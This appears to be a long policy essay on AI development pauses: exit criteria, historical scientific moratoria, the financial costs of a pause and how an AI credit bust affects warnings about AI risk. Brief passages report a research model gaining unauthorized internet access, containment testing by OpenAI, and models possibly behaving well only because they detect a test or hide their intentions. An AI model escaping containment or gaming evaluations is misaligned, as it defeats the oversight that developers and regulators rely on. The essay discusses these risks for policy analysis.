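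A company's research can be dangerous before the company has a model to submit. For example, spies could steal its methods and use them elsewhere. Westover compares the approach to driving toward a cliff and planning to brake at the edge.

Westover would rather limit what goes into AI research. A law could forbid companies from using models less than six months old for research, or cap their research compute at 10% of its end-of-2026 level. Inspectors could easily check such rules by looking at a model's age or auditing chips. But these rules give no indication of when it would be safe to lift them. Larsen and Dean have no safety test for ending their 15% cap on capability research either.

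Developers have started to look for better measures. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposes that they compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has published the company's own figures, even though they help competitors see where it stands. Under the plan Kaplan describes, each developer would adopt common limits and promise not to cross one until its ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone.

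That would make half of the condition measurable. But perplexity doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, so a developer could stay below a limit and still make its model much better at hacking or research. The milestones for understanding and monitoring are harder to define, and each developer would judge its own. Outside institutions could judge them instead, but such institutions barely exist. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Markup Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found this gap in a governance proposal that OpenAI published in June. The proposal was far more specific about overriding state laws than about thresholds, how to measure them or who would assess them.

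Amodei instead wants states to be free to set stricter rules than the federal government, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees. A developer could then satisfy the federal agency and still have to wait for a state. That would make a premature restart less likely, but it would also raise the risk of an endless wait.

### OpenAI's halt in September

OpenAI has already paused training and restarted it. Axios reports that Sam Altman said the July break-in forced the company to pause its own training. From September 20 to October 1, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited internet access.

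In November, OpenAI described its new controls in *Managing frontier AI risk*. Frontier models are trained without live internet access, and the company continually uses its strongest models to look for ways out of the containment. A central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. OpenAI also requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff, and another before release.

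OpenAI could restart after eleven days because it had a specific fault to fix. Engineers can check that a connection to the internet is closed. Ending a pause over alignment would require showing that a model would behave well if the connection were open, which engineers can't check in the same way. OpenAI was also the only judge of whether it had done enough, and no law would have prevented it from restarting after one day with nothing changed.

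### Plan A, a treaty and two public appeals

Plan A, the scenario in the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, has the longest timetable of the detailed proposals. *AI 2040* presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029. They share research data so that each can check on the other, and they cap AI at the level of top human experts from 2030 to 2035. A full pause follows until 2040, when they begin to build superintelligence. Without the agreement, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030.

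The restart in 2040 is an event in a story, but Lifland states the underlying goal as a condition, which is that nobody should build AI that could destroy humanity until people know "with high confidence" how to do so safely. The two governments would have to decide when that condition was met. Both would expect enormous gains from restarting, so they might agree to accept weak evidence. Or one might remain unconvinced long after 2040. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, a summary of an interview with the group's head, Daniel Kokotajlo, describes a slowdown in which only 8% of Americans do paid work by the mid-2030s. Elections in such a country could easily affect the timing of a restart more than anything alignment researchers found.

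AI Futures also has a restart rule that does not depend on safety. It wants the United States to stop AI research as soon as possible and then negotiate with China. If talks fail and China seems determined to race, Lifland would have American developers resume as slowly as they can without losing. This protects the United States if China never intended to stop, but it also lets China decide when the pause ends.

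*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that forbids superintelligence until people can develop it safely, which could take decades. Its drafters concede that the United States would give up its lead, that inspections could leak secrets, and that industry and financial markets would bear costs. AI Futures calls this kind of complete halt Plan S. *A short summary of AI 2040* describes Plan S as permanent even though the treaty has an end condition, which suggests that some readers have little faith that anyone could meet it.

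The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and "strong public buy-in". It does not specify who would decide when these conditions are met. A government could therefore justify restarting development by appointing a sympathetic panel and commissioning a favorable poll, or justify keeping the ban by pointing to any group of dissenting scientists.

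According to AI Futures, the lab employees who signed the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier* want the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown. They aren't asking for a slowdown yet, so the letter doesn't need exit criteria. Reece (2026) quotes their reason, that society "may need the option to buy time". Their modest request helped the letter attract people who disagree about when to slow down. But a government could grant it in full and pay for years of research on monitoring and verification without ever slowing AI development.

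### Which scientific moratoria ended

Biologists have stopped work for safety reasons several times, and some of those halts ended in a way AI developers might hope to copy. In July 1974, Paul Berg and other leading scientists asked colleagues to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Researchers met at Asilomar, California, the following February and agreed to match precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment, such as working in sealed laboratories or using weakened bacteria that could not survive outside. The US National Institutes of Health issued guidelines in 1976 and relaxed them within a few years, as research continued without the feared accidents.

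That moratorium ended quickly because scientists could separate safer experiments from more dangerous ones and learn from the safer ones first, and because they badly wanted the results. After the federal guidelines came out, Cambridge, Massachusetts, still stopped some of the work at Harvard and MIT for several months.

Gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous in order to study them, has a messier history. In January 2012 influenza researchers announced a 60-day halt to some bird flu experiments, which lasted a year. In October 2014 the US government stopped funding certain studies of influenza, SARS and MERS. It lifted the halt in December 2017, once it had a system for expert review of risky proposals. But funding agencies chose which projects to refer, and the reviewers saw only a handful in the first few years. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another halt,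 partly because critics thought the review had failed. An AI regulator could make the same mistake by letting developers decide which of their models counted as frontier.

Human cloning never restarted. After scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in 1997, President Clinton banned federal funding for cloning people and asked private laboratories to hold off. A presidential commission recommended a legal ban that would expire after three to five years unless Congress renewed it. Congress never passed one, but many other countries did, and hardly anyone has pressed them to reconsider. Cloned animals often had serious defects, few people wanted to clone a person, and many opponents would object even if it were safe.

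Like recombinant DNA, AI produces results that many people want, but researchers are less able to divide AI work into safe and unsafe parts. Biologists could test a weakened bacterium and expect it to stay weak, but a model that behaves well in a test may do so only because it detected the test.

### Whether a pause with strict criteria would ever end

Some opponents fear that a temporary pause would become permanent. If developers have to prove that a model isn't hiding its intentions, and no method can prove it, the pause will continue by default. Officials would be blamed more for a disaster after a restart than for benefits that never arrived. Other groups might also want to keep the pause, to protect jobs, for example. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany announced a three-month moratorium on its oldest nuclear reactors. The government then decided to close all of the country's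 reactors, and the last ones closed in 2023.

A pause might also require more policing the longer it lasted. If methods kept improving sixfold a year, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $130,000 in five years, and inspectors would have to watch far more people. A pause would stop most of the research behind that improvement, which would slow it but probably not end it.

Wolajacy favors building superintelligence because they consider never building it worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, worries more narrowly that developers would stop and later resume in a worse position. Leicht prefers to adjust the speed of development, but admits that nobody has said how that would work.

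In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Grace (2026) replies that the risk of not restarting for an extremely long time is low, because people won't forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. Grace compares the objection to someone on fire refusing water for fear of never being warm again, and adds that stopping too much would do far less damage than stopping too little.

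The history of moratoria mostly supports Grace. The halts that lasted covered things that few people wanted or that had substitutes. Germany, for example, had other sources of electricity to replace nuclear power. Rich companies, armies and patients would ask for superintelligence every year. That pressure makes a premature restart more likely than a permanent ban, at least while several countries can build superintelligence. The exception would be a world with a single enforcement system strong enough to resist the pressure, and people who fear that outcome are right that it would be hard to reverse.

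Designers of a pause can also choose whether to risk ending it too early or too late. A law that expires unless the legislature renews it could lapse while models are still dangerous, whereas one that continues until a regulator finds that developers have met the criteria could persist through inertia after the danger has passed. Asilomar's graded rules partly avoided this dilemma by allowing the safest work to restart first. An AI pause could similarly permit research on weaker models, provided that this research did not mainly speed up work on stronger ones.

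### Adding conditions to a credit slowdown

Governments could attach safety conditions to a slowdown that investors had started. The simplest way would be to pass a law during the shortage that capped each developer's research compute at its current level until the developer met those conditions. Companies could still raise money and build data centers, but they would have to use the additional chips to serve customers. The law would barely restrict developers at first, since they could not afford much more research anyway, but it would hold back their research once funding returned.

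Lenders might help enforce such a law out of self-interest. If a regulator could block a tenant's next model, the tenant's rent payments would depend partly on passing the safety tests, so lenders would want to see the results before they lent. Without a law, safety terms in loan contracts would apply only to companies that borrow. Google would escape them almost entirely, and Anthropic has enough cash to wait.

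If a limit were based on current research compute, companies that saw it coming would move chips into research before the government measured them, and whichever company had the most research chips on that date would keep its advantage. Legislators would also have to act fast, because borrowing recovered within two months of September's low. The thresholds and assessors that the law would need do not exist yet. Congress could pass the limit first and let an agency set the conditions for raising it, but every developer would then press the agency to make them easy to meet.

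## How a deliberate pause and a financial bust could cause each other

A pause could bankrupt companies that borrowed in the expectation of rapid AI growth. A bust could make a pause cheaper to adopt, but it would also push governments to rescue the industry. Neither outcome is certain, because companies could still earn money from their existing models during a pause, and the most politically influential companies would probably survive a bust.

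### Slower revenue and fixed debts

A pause could cause defaults just by stopping revenue from growing, because companies have signed leases and ordered chips on the assumption that it will grow quickly. *Financial costs of an AI pause*, a blog post from May 2026, models a strict international pause that begins in January 2028. In this model, revenue in the fast-growing part of the AI industry is $911 billion that year, only 2% less than in 2027. Without the pause, it would have been $1.52 trillion.

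A hypothetical developer one-tenth that size earns $93 billion in 2027, expects $152 billion in 2028, and commits $100 billion of that to data centers and chips. The pause leaves it with $91 billion, so it can't meet its commitments even if it spends nothing on staff. Its landlords were counting on the rent to repay their own lenders. The developer could try to sublet its chips, but other developers would be doing the same.

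Who bears the loss may depend on who ordered the pause. Some contracts excuse a tenant if a government bans the tenant's planned use, but a company that stops voluntarily has no such excuse. Even under a legal ban, a landlord could argue that the tenant can still use the data center to serve customers.

Oracle's New Mexico project shows how a public decision can affect the bond market. Peck (2026), in *The AI borrowing binge is back in the spotlight*, reports that the state's land commissioner rejected part of the plans over the summer, causing delays that led to Oracle's force majeure notice. When news of the notice broke on September 24, credit spreads jumped on other data-center bonds that depend on rent from Oracle, then narrowed somewhat by the end of the day. A national pause would affect many data-center tenants at once.

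CoreWeave is the only tenant behind seven of the 20 high-yield data-center bonds that Morgan Stanley tracks, which together amount to $14.1 billion, Wallstreetcn reports. Investors already worry most about unfinished projects. At the end of September, the spread on the seven bonds averaged about 4 percentage points, but it was 2.2 points for a site due for completion in October 2026 and 5.6 points for one due in March 2028. A pause would probably widen this gap, because unfinished sites would need customers in a market that had stopped growing.

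Even the prospect of a pause can make borrowing more expensive. If lenders see a 5% chance each year of a pause that would cost them 60% of their money, they need about 3 percentage points (5% × 60%) of extra interest to break even. A serious political debate could therefore slow construction even if no law passes.

### An estimate of what a pause would cost

*Financial costs of an AI pause* assumes that in late 2027 governments come to see AI as slightly more dangerous than nuclear weapons. An international agency then restricts large data centers for two years. Spending on training falls by 90%, and capabilities improve at a fifth of the unregulated speed, rising to half after 2030.

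| Group of companies | Immediate change in share value | Change after a year |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmakers | −56% | −50% |
| Hyperscalers | −34% | −24% |
| Frontier developers | −69% | −64% |
| AI applications | −44% | −34% |
| Rest of the S&P 500 | −12% | −1% |
| Whole S&P 500 | −28% | −18% |

The immediate loss is about $20 trillion, and the length of the pause hardly affects it. A one-year pause lowers the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, by 27.5%, and a four-year pause by 29.6%. Other assumptions matter more. The fall is 19% if AI is one of several important technologies and most of its value comes from existing models, and 36% if AI dominates economic growth and most of its value depends on new training runs.

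The result also depends on the model's assumption that investors expect annual economic growth to reach 30% by 2040 if nobody regulates AI, which gives them a great deal to lose. The model also assumes that AI shares are not in a bubble when the pause begins. If they were, some of the $20 trillion would have disappeared anyway.

The figures are also inconsistent, because the model's output lists an "implied" loss of $840 trillion for AI companies worth only $37 trillion before the pause. The percentages in the table must come from some other step and are best treated as one investor's informed guess.

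One commenter objected that the post confuses the stock market with the economy. Money that leaves AI shares can move to the next most promising industry within days, though workers and equipment take longer to follow. The model partly reflects this, since companies outside AI regain nearly all of their value within a year. It also predicts interest rates of about 7% in 2029 with a pause and 11% without one, and the lower rate would help homebuyers and ordinary businesses.

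### How exposed the economy is

Axios reported in July that about 40% of the American stock market depends on what investors believe about AI, and that a record one-third of US wealth depends on those shares. It does not explain how it chose which companies to count. In the blog post's model, AI companies lose 43% of their value at first. If a third of the country's wealth fell by that much, Americans would be about 14% poorer on paper.

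The boom has added much less to economic output. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), the economist Jason Furman estimated that building data centers had raised US gross domestic product (GDP) by about 0.3% so far, or about 0.6% including the effects of the stock-market boom. Parekh's figure for AI investment is much larger, at 3.6% of GDP (railroad investment peaked at 2.2%). The figures differ mainly because most of the money goes to imported equipment, which adds to other countries' output. Much of the direct damage from a halt in construction would therefore fall on chipmakers abroad.

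Falling share prices could hurt the domestic economy more than halted construction would. Economists often assume that households cut their spending by two to five cents for each dollar of wealth they lose. The loss in the model is $12.7 trillion after one year, so spending would fall by roughly $250 billion to $630 billion, or 1% to 2% of GDP. The true figure would be lower because foreigners own some of the shares, but this estimate leaves out defaults, which could make banks less willing to lend to anyone.

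### What markets did after the September calls

*Financial costs of an AI pause* predicted in May that debate about a pause might move AI shares within a year. The debate moved them four months later. Amodei's essay appeared on Saturday, September 12, and Altman and Musk endorsed slowing down the same weekend.

On Monday the S&P 500 fell by 0.48% and its technology sector by 1.67%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026). The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026) reports that Nvidia closed down 3.3% and that the memory makers Micron and Sandisk lost about 5%.

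But shares in some of the largest buyers of chips rose. Roytburg (2026), in *Wall Street's AI doomsday trade is here*, reports that by late morning Alphabet was up almost 2%, Microsoft 1.6% and Meta 1.4%. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, said that if progress slowed, the hyperscalers could stop building and collect the income from what they had already built. Amazon's cash flow similarly surged when it cut back on new warehouses after the pandemic.

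This is the opposite of the 34% fall that the blog post predicts for hyperscalers. The two are compatible if investors expected a mild slowdown that would save these companies money without losing them much future business. Many investors probably didn't expect a slowdown. Luria doubted that the slowdown was real, because no company had announced a halt to training.

The size of the market's fall suggests the same. If a strict pause would lower the S&P 500 by 28%, a fall of 0.48% implies that investors raised their estimate of the chance of a pause by less than two percentage points. The actual increase was probably even smaller, since oil prices and government bond yields were also rising and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that week.

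The market for AI debt was still open on September 23, nine days after the shares fell, when a Virginia data center leased to CoreWeave sold $1.12 billion of bonds. The severe bond selloff in mid-October had mostly financial causes. Phillips and Peck (2026), in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*, could not identify a single reason for the worst day, October 14, but note that high inflation figures had just pushed up interest rates. By then CoreWeave owed nearly $50 billion, according to *Cost of AI default insurance spikes as data centre confidence wobbles*, a Reuters story published by KSL.

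Safety concerns may have contributed a little to the credit pullback by delaying OpenAI's stock-market listing. Altman confirmed in September that OpenAI would delay the listing until 2027. Xinhua links the delay to the safety debate, and 赵 counts it among the triggers of the October selloff. But OpenAI's revenue was already below what it had told investors, which was reason enough to wait.

### Whether a pause would become an AI winter

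Wolajacy, who thinks AI investment depends on momentum, concludes that "a pause probably equals an AI winter". Wolajacy argues that AI progress looks exponential only because investment has grown exponentially, and that the acceleration disappears after adjusting for spending. In this view, investors would be slow to return after a pause, and AI would improve only as fast as chips do until they returned.

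Investors' behavior in 2026 is evidence against the claim that they are slow to return. By November AI borrowing had recovered, and investors bought Anthropic's new shares ten weeks after its chief executive had called for slower development. The Chinese developer Z.ai raised $5 billion on the weekend of that call. These events show that talk of a slowdown doesn't destroy demand for AI shares, but they followed a scare rather than a two-year halt, so they aren't evidence that investors would wait patiently through a real pause.

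An AI winter would also slow progress sharply without stopping it. If spending on compute stayed flat but each dollar bought 40% more computing every year, compute would grow 1.4-fold a year instead of 4.5-fold. In the model of Whitfill and colleagues, AI's time horizon would then double about every 16 months instead of every 3.5. Progress would be faster if researchers kept improving their methods without more chips.

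The argument is stronger for a pause with no clear end. A company can justify building a data center for a restart in 2030, but not for one on an unknown date under unknown rules. The argument is also stronger if the pause cuts off revenue. Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, describes a version that would keep revenue coming in. A company would stop capability research, move the researchers to alignment and products, and resume training if its competitors did not follow. It would keep its staff and its customers, both of which investors would look for afterward.

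Irving's version would still hurt companies that build for growth. If the developer in Larsen and Dean's example moved all of its capability compute to customers, the compute it could offer them would more than quadruple, from 19% of its total to 83%. Prices would fall unless demand grew just as much, and neoclouds would struggle to rent out new chips. A pause could therefore cause a bust among companies that build for growth while leaving developers able to restart.

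### How a bust would change the politics of a pause

Stopping AI has become more expensive as investment has grown. *We need a hardware moratorium now* puts the cost in 2023 at tens of billions of dollars of venture capital. By 2026, trillions of dollars in share value depended on AI. A bust would bring the cost partway back down. If AI shares had already halved when a pause began, the 43% fall in the blog post's model would cost about $8 trillion instead of $16 trillion. Legislators would also face fewer complaints about cancelled construction, because lenders would already have cancelled much of it.

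A bust would do less to weaken the industry's lobbying. Political campaigns are cheap compared with data centers. Leading the Future, a group of political committees that opposes strict AI regulation, started in 2025 with more than $100 million from technology investors and executives. That is about 0.25% of the cash Amazon's operations generated in one quarter. The companies most likely to fail are neoclouds, while Google, Microsoft and Meta could keep lobbying as before.

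The survivors could also argue more strongly against a pause by telling Congress that it would destroy jobs during a recession. President Trump already rejects a slowdown for fear of losing to China, and a wave of bankruptcies would make it easier to present subsidies as a matter of national security. A bailout would give the government leverage over a developer but also a financial reason not to use it, because a government that had lent to the developer or taken a stake in it would lose money if a pause reduced the developer's revenue.

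The order of events matters too. If a pause came first and a crash followed, voters would probably blame the pause, even for losses that would have happened anyway. *Financial costs of an AI pause* predicts "medium-sized" political pressure to weaken a pause for economic reasons. If the crash came first, nobody could blame the pause for it, but officials would have to impose new limits on an industry they were trying to save.

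### Whether developers want a slowdown because they are short of money

Michael Burry, an investor famous for predicting the 2008 housing crash, called it "self-serving" for OpenAI and Anthropic to ask for slower development. *Michael Burry Makes Bold Claim About OpenAI And Anthropic* (Scott, 2026) reports his argument that rules would protect companies that already have money, staff and data centers from newer competitors. According to Lenta.ru's *Страх перед темпами развития ИИ связали с саморекламой OpenAI и Anthropic* (2026), he also argued that apocalyptic warnings make the companies sound more valuable before they sell shares to the public. *Michael Burry says there is no AI danger* (Mark, 2026) reports his claim that the companies are panicking because growth is slowing.

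EconoTimes' *Big AI wants to slow down AI research*, an article from The Conversation, makes a similar case more cautiously. It accepts that the summer's hacking incidents may have forced the companies to act. But it points out that a slowdown would give overstretched developers time to earn back what they have spent, and could head off stricter laws such as Senator Bernie Sanders' proposed ban on superintelligence. It adds that a slowdown could give the companies a respectable excuse if models stopped improving.

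The excuse theory fits the evidence badly. METR found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, so there was no plateau to hide in autumn 2026. The excuse theory also conflicts with the hype theory, since a company can't easily excite investors about future growth while preparing them for less of it.

The timing suggests that a shortage of money did not prompt the calls to slow down. Axios reports that on June 4 Anthropic first called for a coordinated way to pause, the same month that AI borrowing peaked. By late July, Altman was telling reporters about the need to slow down. Lenders pulled back only in the autumn, though the companies may have known about their own difficulties earlier.

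Mills (2026) argues in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that financial pressure pushes developers to move fast, because they need steadily better models to justify their valuations and to stop customers from switching to cheaper open-weight ones. This is true of a company acting alone, but less so of an agreement that binds everyone, which would let every developer spend less on research without falling behind. The rise in some hyperscalers' shares on September 14 suggests that investors saw this too.

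The charge is more plausible against OpenAI, which was struggling to raise money on the terms it wanted, than against Anthropic, which was not. But Anthropic has had more demand for compute than it could supply, so it could benefit from a rule that stopped competitors with more compute from using it for research.

A company's public call for an industry-wide slowdown is weak evidence of its motives, because a company worried about safety and one short of money would both make it. Its later actions are better evidence.

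| Evidence | If the motive is safety | If the motive is money |
|---|---|---|
| What happens when funding returns | The company keeps its limits | It speeds up again |
| What it cuts | Capability research it could afford | Construction, and research that earns nothing, including on safety |
| What it delays | Also products that customers would pay for | Mainly spending |
| Which rules it supports | Rules that restrict leading companies, with outside inspection | Rules that mainly burden smaller or newer competitors |
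| What it tells investors in private | The same dangers it describes in public | A need to save cash or compute |

So far the evidence leans toward safety as Anthropic's motive, because it delayed pretraining by six weeks and held back the general release of new models when it could easily raise money. But it lost little by doing so, and a company might accept a small loss to improve its reputation. OpenAI's eleven-day halt followed a specific security failure, which explains the halt better than a shortage of cash does, since such a short pause saves very little money.

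If a company stopped capability research on its own, as Irving proposes, that would be much stronger evidence of sincerity, because it would risk its lead and could not count on its competitors to stop too. If a company later abandoned its limits, its original motive would be harder to judge. It might have wanted only to save money, or it might have been sincere and given in when a competitor caught up.

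## Whether a bust would discredit warnings about AI risk

A bust would raise doubts about the judgment of everyone who has warned that AI will soon be powerful enough to be dangerous. They would probably lose some influence for a while, even if AI kept improving. The short scare in the autumn of 2026 gives some reason to think the loss would be smaller than they fear, though it was not a full bust.

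### How a crash could look like a refutation

The fear rests on a chain of reasoning:

1. People who warn about AI risk gained a hearing in government largely by being right that AI would improve faster than most people expected.
2. Voters and politicians can't easily judge AI models for themselves, so many of them treat share prices as a sign of how well the technology is doing.
3. A crash would therefore look to them like proof that companies had oversold AI.
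4. Anyone who seems to have been wrong about how powerful AI would become also seems wrong about how dangerous it would become.
5. Warnings would therefore lose influence after a crash, whatever had happened to the danger.

In 2024, some people in AI safety were already worried that a bust would discredit their warnings. They expected opponents to call them alarmists who had fallen for another bubble, and new laws to be harder to pass for years because AI would no longer seem urgent. They did not think this reaction would be rational. Even if a halving of AI share prices meant that transformative AI would arrive a couple of years later, there would still be good reason to prepare for it.

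A more detailed version comes from Leicht, in *Bubble Politics*, an essay written after OpenAI released GPT-5. Leicht thinks that AI progress is real but that there is also a bubble. Investors have to bet on chips, data centers or particular companies rather than on AI in general, and many of these bets conflict. For example, Leicht thinks investors were betting both that a few countries will run AI models for the whole world and that each country will need its own computing capacity. Similarly, if AI developers keep most of the revenue, the startups that build products on their models will lose out. As it becomes clearer which future is coming, investors will sell the assets that depended on a different one.

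Political support could then fall along with share prices. AI companies rely on governments for permits, energy, favorable copyright rules and large contracts. If politicians hear that AI has failed and withdraw their support, investors would have another reason to sell. Leicht still expects AI progress to continue, because the leading developers depend least on any one scenario and most of the money for the next few years of computing is already committed.

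Leicht expects four political consequences:

- Experts who stressed the most dramatic forecasts lose credibility, because policymakers keep notes of what they heard.
- Policies that promote AI lose credibility too. Environmentalists, unions and copyright holders who opposed them claim vindication.
- Proposals to prevent catastrophes suffer, since they often require a belief in very fast progress.
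- Populist attacks on AI become more attractive, because politicians can now wave away what experts say about its effects.

Leicht advises advocates to deliberately do nothing after a crash. Those whose reputations rest on aggressive forecasts should avoid publicity for a while and return when discussion of AI picks up again. They could truthfully say that they had predicted better models, not higher share prices, but repeating this would only remind people of their other predictions. Leicht also thinks it is too late to start hedging. Sam Altman tried to hedge by talking about a bubble, and policymakers recognized what he was doing.

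Leicht does see a possible benefit. Policymakers might stop judging AI by the products on sale and pay more attention to models that companies use internally, which carry some of the greatest risks.

### Why a fall in share prices is weak evidence about AI

The argument is weakest where it draws conclusions about the technology from share prices. A simple formula for the value of a company is its yearly profit divided by (*r* − *g*), where *r* is the return investors demand and *g* is the rate at which they expect profit to grow. A company that earns $10 billion, with profit growing 5% a year, is worth about $333 billion if investors demand 8%. If interest rates rise and investors demand 10%, its value falls by 40% to $200 billion, although its products and profits have not changed.

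Competition can also keep profits low even as capabilities improve. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble* points out that open-weight models trail the best large language models (LLMs) by months, which limits what the leading companies can charge. AI could therefore transform the economy while its customers got most of the benefit and its investors lost money.

The same post argues that if there is a bubble, language models can't be a path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Advocates fear the public will make the same mistake. The conclusion doesn't follow if AI can be both transformational and a bubble. The post also cites other evidence, such as persistent errors, few new products and no mass unemployment. But a commenter replied that the economic effects would stay limited until near the end of the process,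 while models still fell short of people in most respects. METR later found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before, which also counts against the post's claim that progress was slow outside coding.

Nvidia's history shows that a crash in share prices can be a poor guide to progress in AI. Its shares lost more than half their value in 2018 and again in 2022. Google released BERT, a language model that broke many records, in October 2018, as the first fall began. OpenAI released ChatGPT about six weeks after the shares hit their 2022 low.

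How much a crash should change someone's mind about AI risk depends on how much more likely a crash is when AI has stalled than when it hasn't. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that AI will become extremely dangerous within five years. If a crash has a 40% chance of happening when AI is on course to become that dangerous and a 50% chance when it isn't, a crash should lower their estimate only to 44%. If the two chances are 20% and 80%, their estimate should fall to 20%. The second pair of numbers would make sense if investors could see a stall coming and little else caused crashes, but interest rates and debt cause many of them.

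Share prices can even fall because investors take the warnings more seriously, as some technology shares did after Amodei's September essay.

In a different kind of bust, models would stop improving for a year or more while developers still had plenty of chips. People who had predicted rapid progress would then have been wrong, and it would be right to trust those forecasters' next prediction less.

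### The disappointment over GPT-5

The release of GPT-5 suggests that the public can draw this conclusion without a crash. OpenAI released the model on August 7, 2025, more than two years after GPT-4, and many people found it underwhelming. Some users missed the previous model so much that OpenAI brought it back for paying customers within days. Leicht found that policymakers were soon asking whether GPT-5 had flopped and what that meant for AI.

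Two days after the release, David Sacks, President Trump's adviser on AI, wrote on X that the "doomer" narratives had been wrong. He argued that they had predicted a rapid takeoff in which one model would leave the rest behind, whereas competing models were performing at similar levels.

Yet GPT-5 was roughly on trend. METR put its 50% time horizon at about 2 hours and 17 minutes, up from about an hour and a half for o3, which OpenAI had released less than four months earlier. That is close to the increase that a doubling every seven months would produce, and progress then sped up. OpenAI had used its most famous name for a model that was mainly a better product, so people who had expected a leap thought progress had stalled.

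The damage to policy seems to have been modest. On September 29, 2025, less than eight weeks after GPT-5's release, California enacted SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Sacks already opposed strict regulation before the release, which disappointed and gave him a new argument for that position. This is a limited test of how a bust would affect policy, though, because investors were still putting large sums into AI.

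### What happened to the warnings in autumn 2026

The selloff of 2026 is a better test, because share prices fell while AI was improving quickly. In the week ending November 20, the Nasdaq fell 10%, its steepest weekly drop since 2020, and its companies lost more than $4 trillion in value, according to *The AI crash is what the revolution needs* (Croucher, 2026). Nvidia's shares fell 23% that week, though it had just reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion, more than twice as much as a year earlier.

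Croucher, an editor at Newsweek, said the fall reflected doubts about how companies pay for AI, not about AI itself. He pointed to government bond yields near 5%, an interest-rate rise that investors expected to continue, and a leadership crisis at Nvidia. He drew the distinction that advocates feared nobody would make, though one editor may not be typical of the public.

Americans were already worried about AI before the selloff. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll published on September 30, 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival and 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast and 8% too slowly. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that people wanted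 to slow AI down but not stop it.

Support for regulation was also growing. Two thirds of Americans wanted more of it, up six percentage points since December 2025, and 12% wanted less, according to Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Those who wanted more included 74% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans.

These polls don't show whether people were still worried after the crash. Navigator Research published its report on October 21, but its results are dated October 5, before the worst of the bond selloff. On November 16, Roser's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (2026) compared five recent surveys and found more negative than positive views of AI in every one. In the Pew survey, for example, 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned. But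 people had answered those surveys before the Nasdaq's worst week. A Reuters/Ipsos poll from early November, after the bond selloff, found that 56% of registered voters disapproved of President Trump's handling of AI and 26% approved, according to EconoTimes' *Poll Finds 56% Disapprove of Trump's Handling of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Voters could disapprove for many reasons besides wanting stricter safety rules.

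Longer trends suggest that political identity affects these opinions at least as much as news about the technology does. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI could end humanity. By September 2026, the figures were 61% and 44%, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. Three years of major progress in AI barely changed conservatives' level of concern, so a fall in share prices might not change it either.

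This shift also weakens part of Leicht's argument. When Leicht wrote, neither the right nor the left backed the safety movement, because the right disliked regulation and the left didn't believe Silicon Valley's claims about rapid progress. By September 2026 two prominent progressives, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, were proposing a bill to ban superintelligence. According to Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, the bill would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and some violations would carry prison terms of up to 20 years. The bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican Congress.

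Those odds changed somewhat on November 3, when Democrats won control of Congress in the midterm elections, about three weeks after the worst day of the bond selloff. *A glossary for AI cultists vs. us* (Jarvis, 2026) describes a story that Politico published on November 6, the day after the Nasdaq 100 entered a correction. The story credited "safety hawks, populists, and child-safety advocates" with uniting against AI companies and their data centers, and its headline described the winners as AI doomers. The selloff may have hurt the reputation of people who warn about AI, but a major political publication still treated them as a rising force.

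Developers also kept issuing warnings. On November 30, ten days after the Nasdaq's worst week ended, Amodei again called for more regulation, and OpenAI echoed him. Parekh expects the new Congress to be more willing to slow AI down. But it does not meet until January 2027, so its votes cannot yet show whether the crash changed legislators' minds.

Politics helped cause the selloff. Dan Ives, a technology analyst whom Croucher quotes, listed the Democratic victory and the backlash against data centers among the reasons for it. If investors sold partly because they expected stricter rules, the fall in prices resulted from the warnings' influence and is hardly evidence against them. The scare was also brief. AI borrowing recovered in November, and Anthropic's shares were at record highs by early December. Two years of bankruptcies and layoffs would test the warnings' credibility much more severely.

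### Anger at the companies could go either way

A bust could also increase demand for regulation, because it would discredit the companies that oppose it. Leicht's second and fourth consequences both suggest this. People who had paid higher electricity bills because of data centers, or lost savings when AI shares fell, would have little sympathy for executives who asked for lighter regulation.

But many of these people want rules that have little to do with losing control of AI. *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (International Business Times, 2026) reports that 84% of registered voters in an early October Reuters/Ipsos poll saw AI as a threat to American workers. Ortutay and Sanders found that about as many adults wanted the government to protect workers as wanted it to keep AI under human control. A legislature could respond by taxing data centers, restricting chatbots for children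 and protecting some jobs, while still letting developers train any models they liked.

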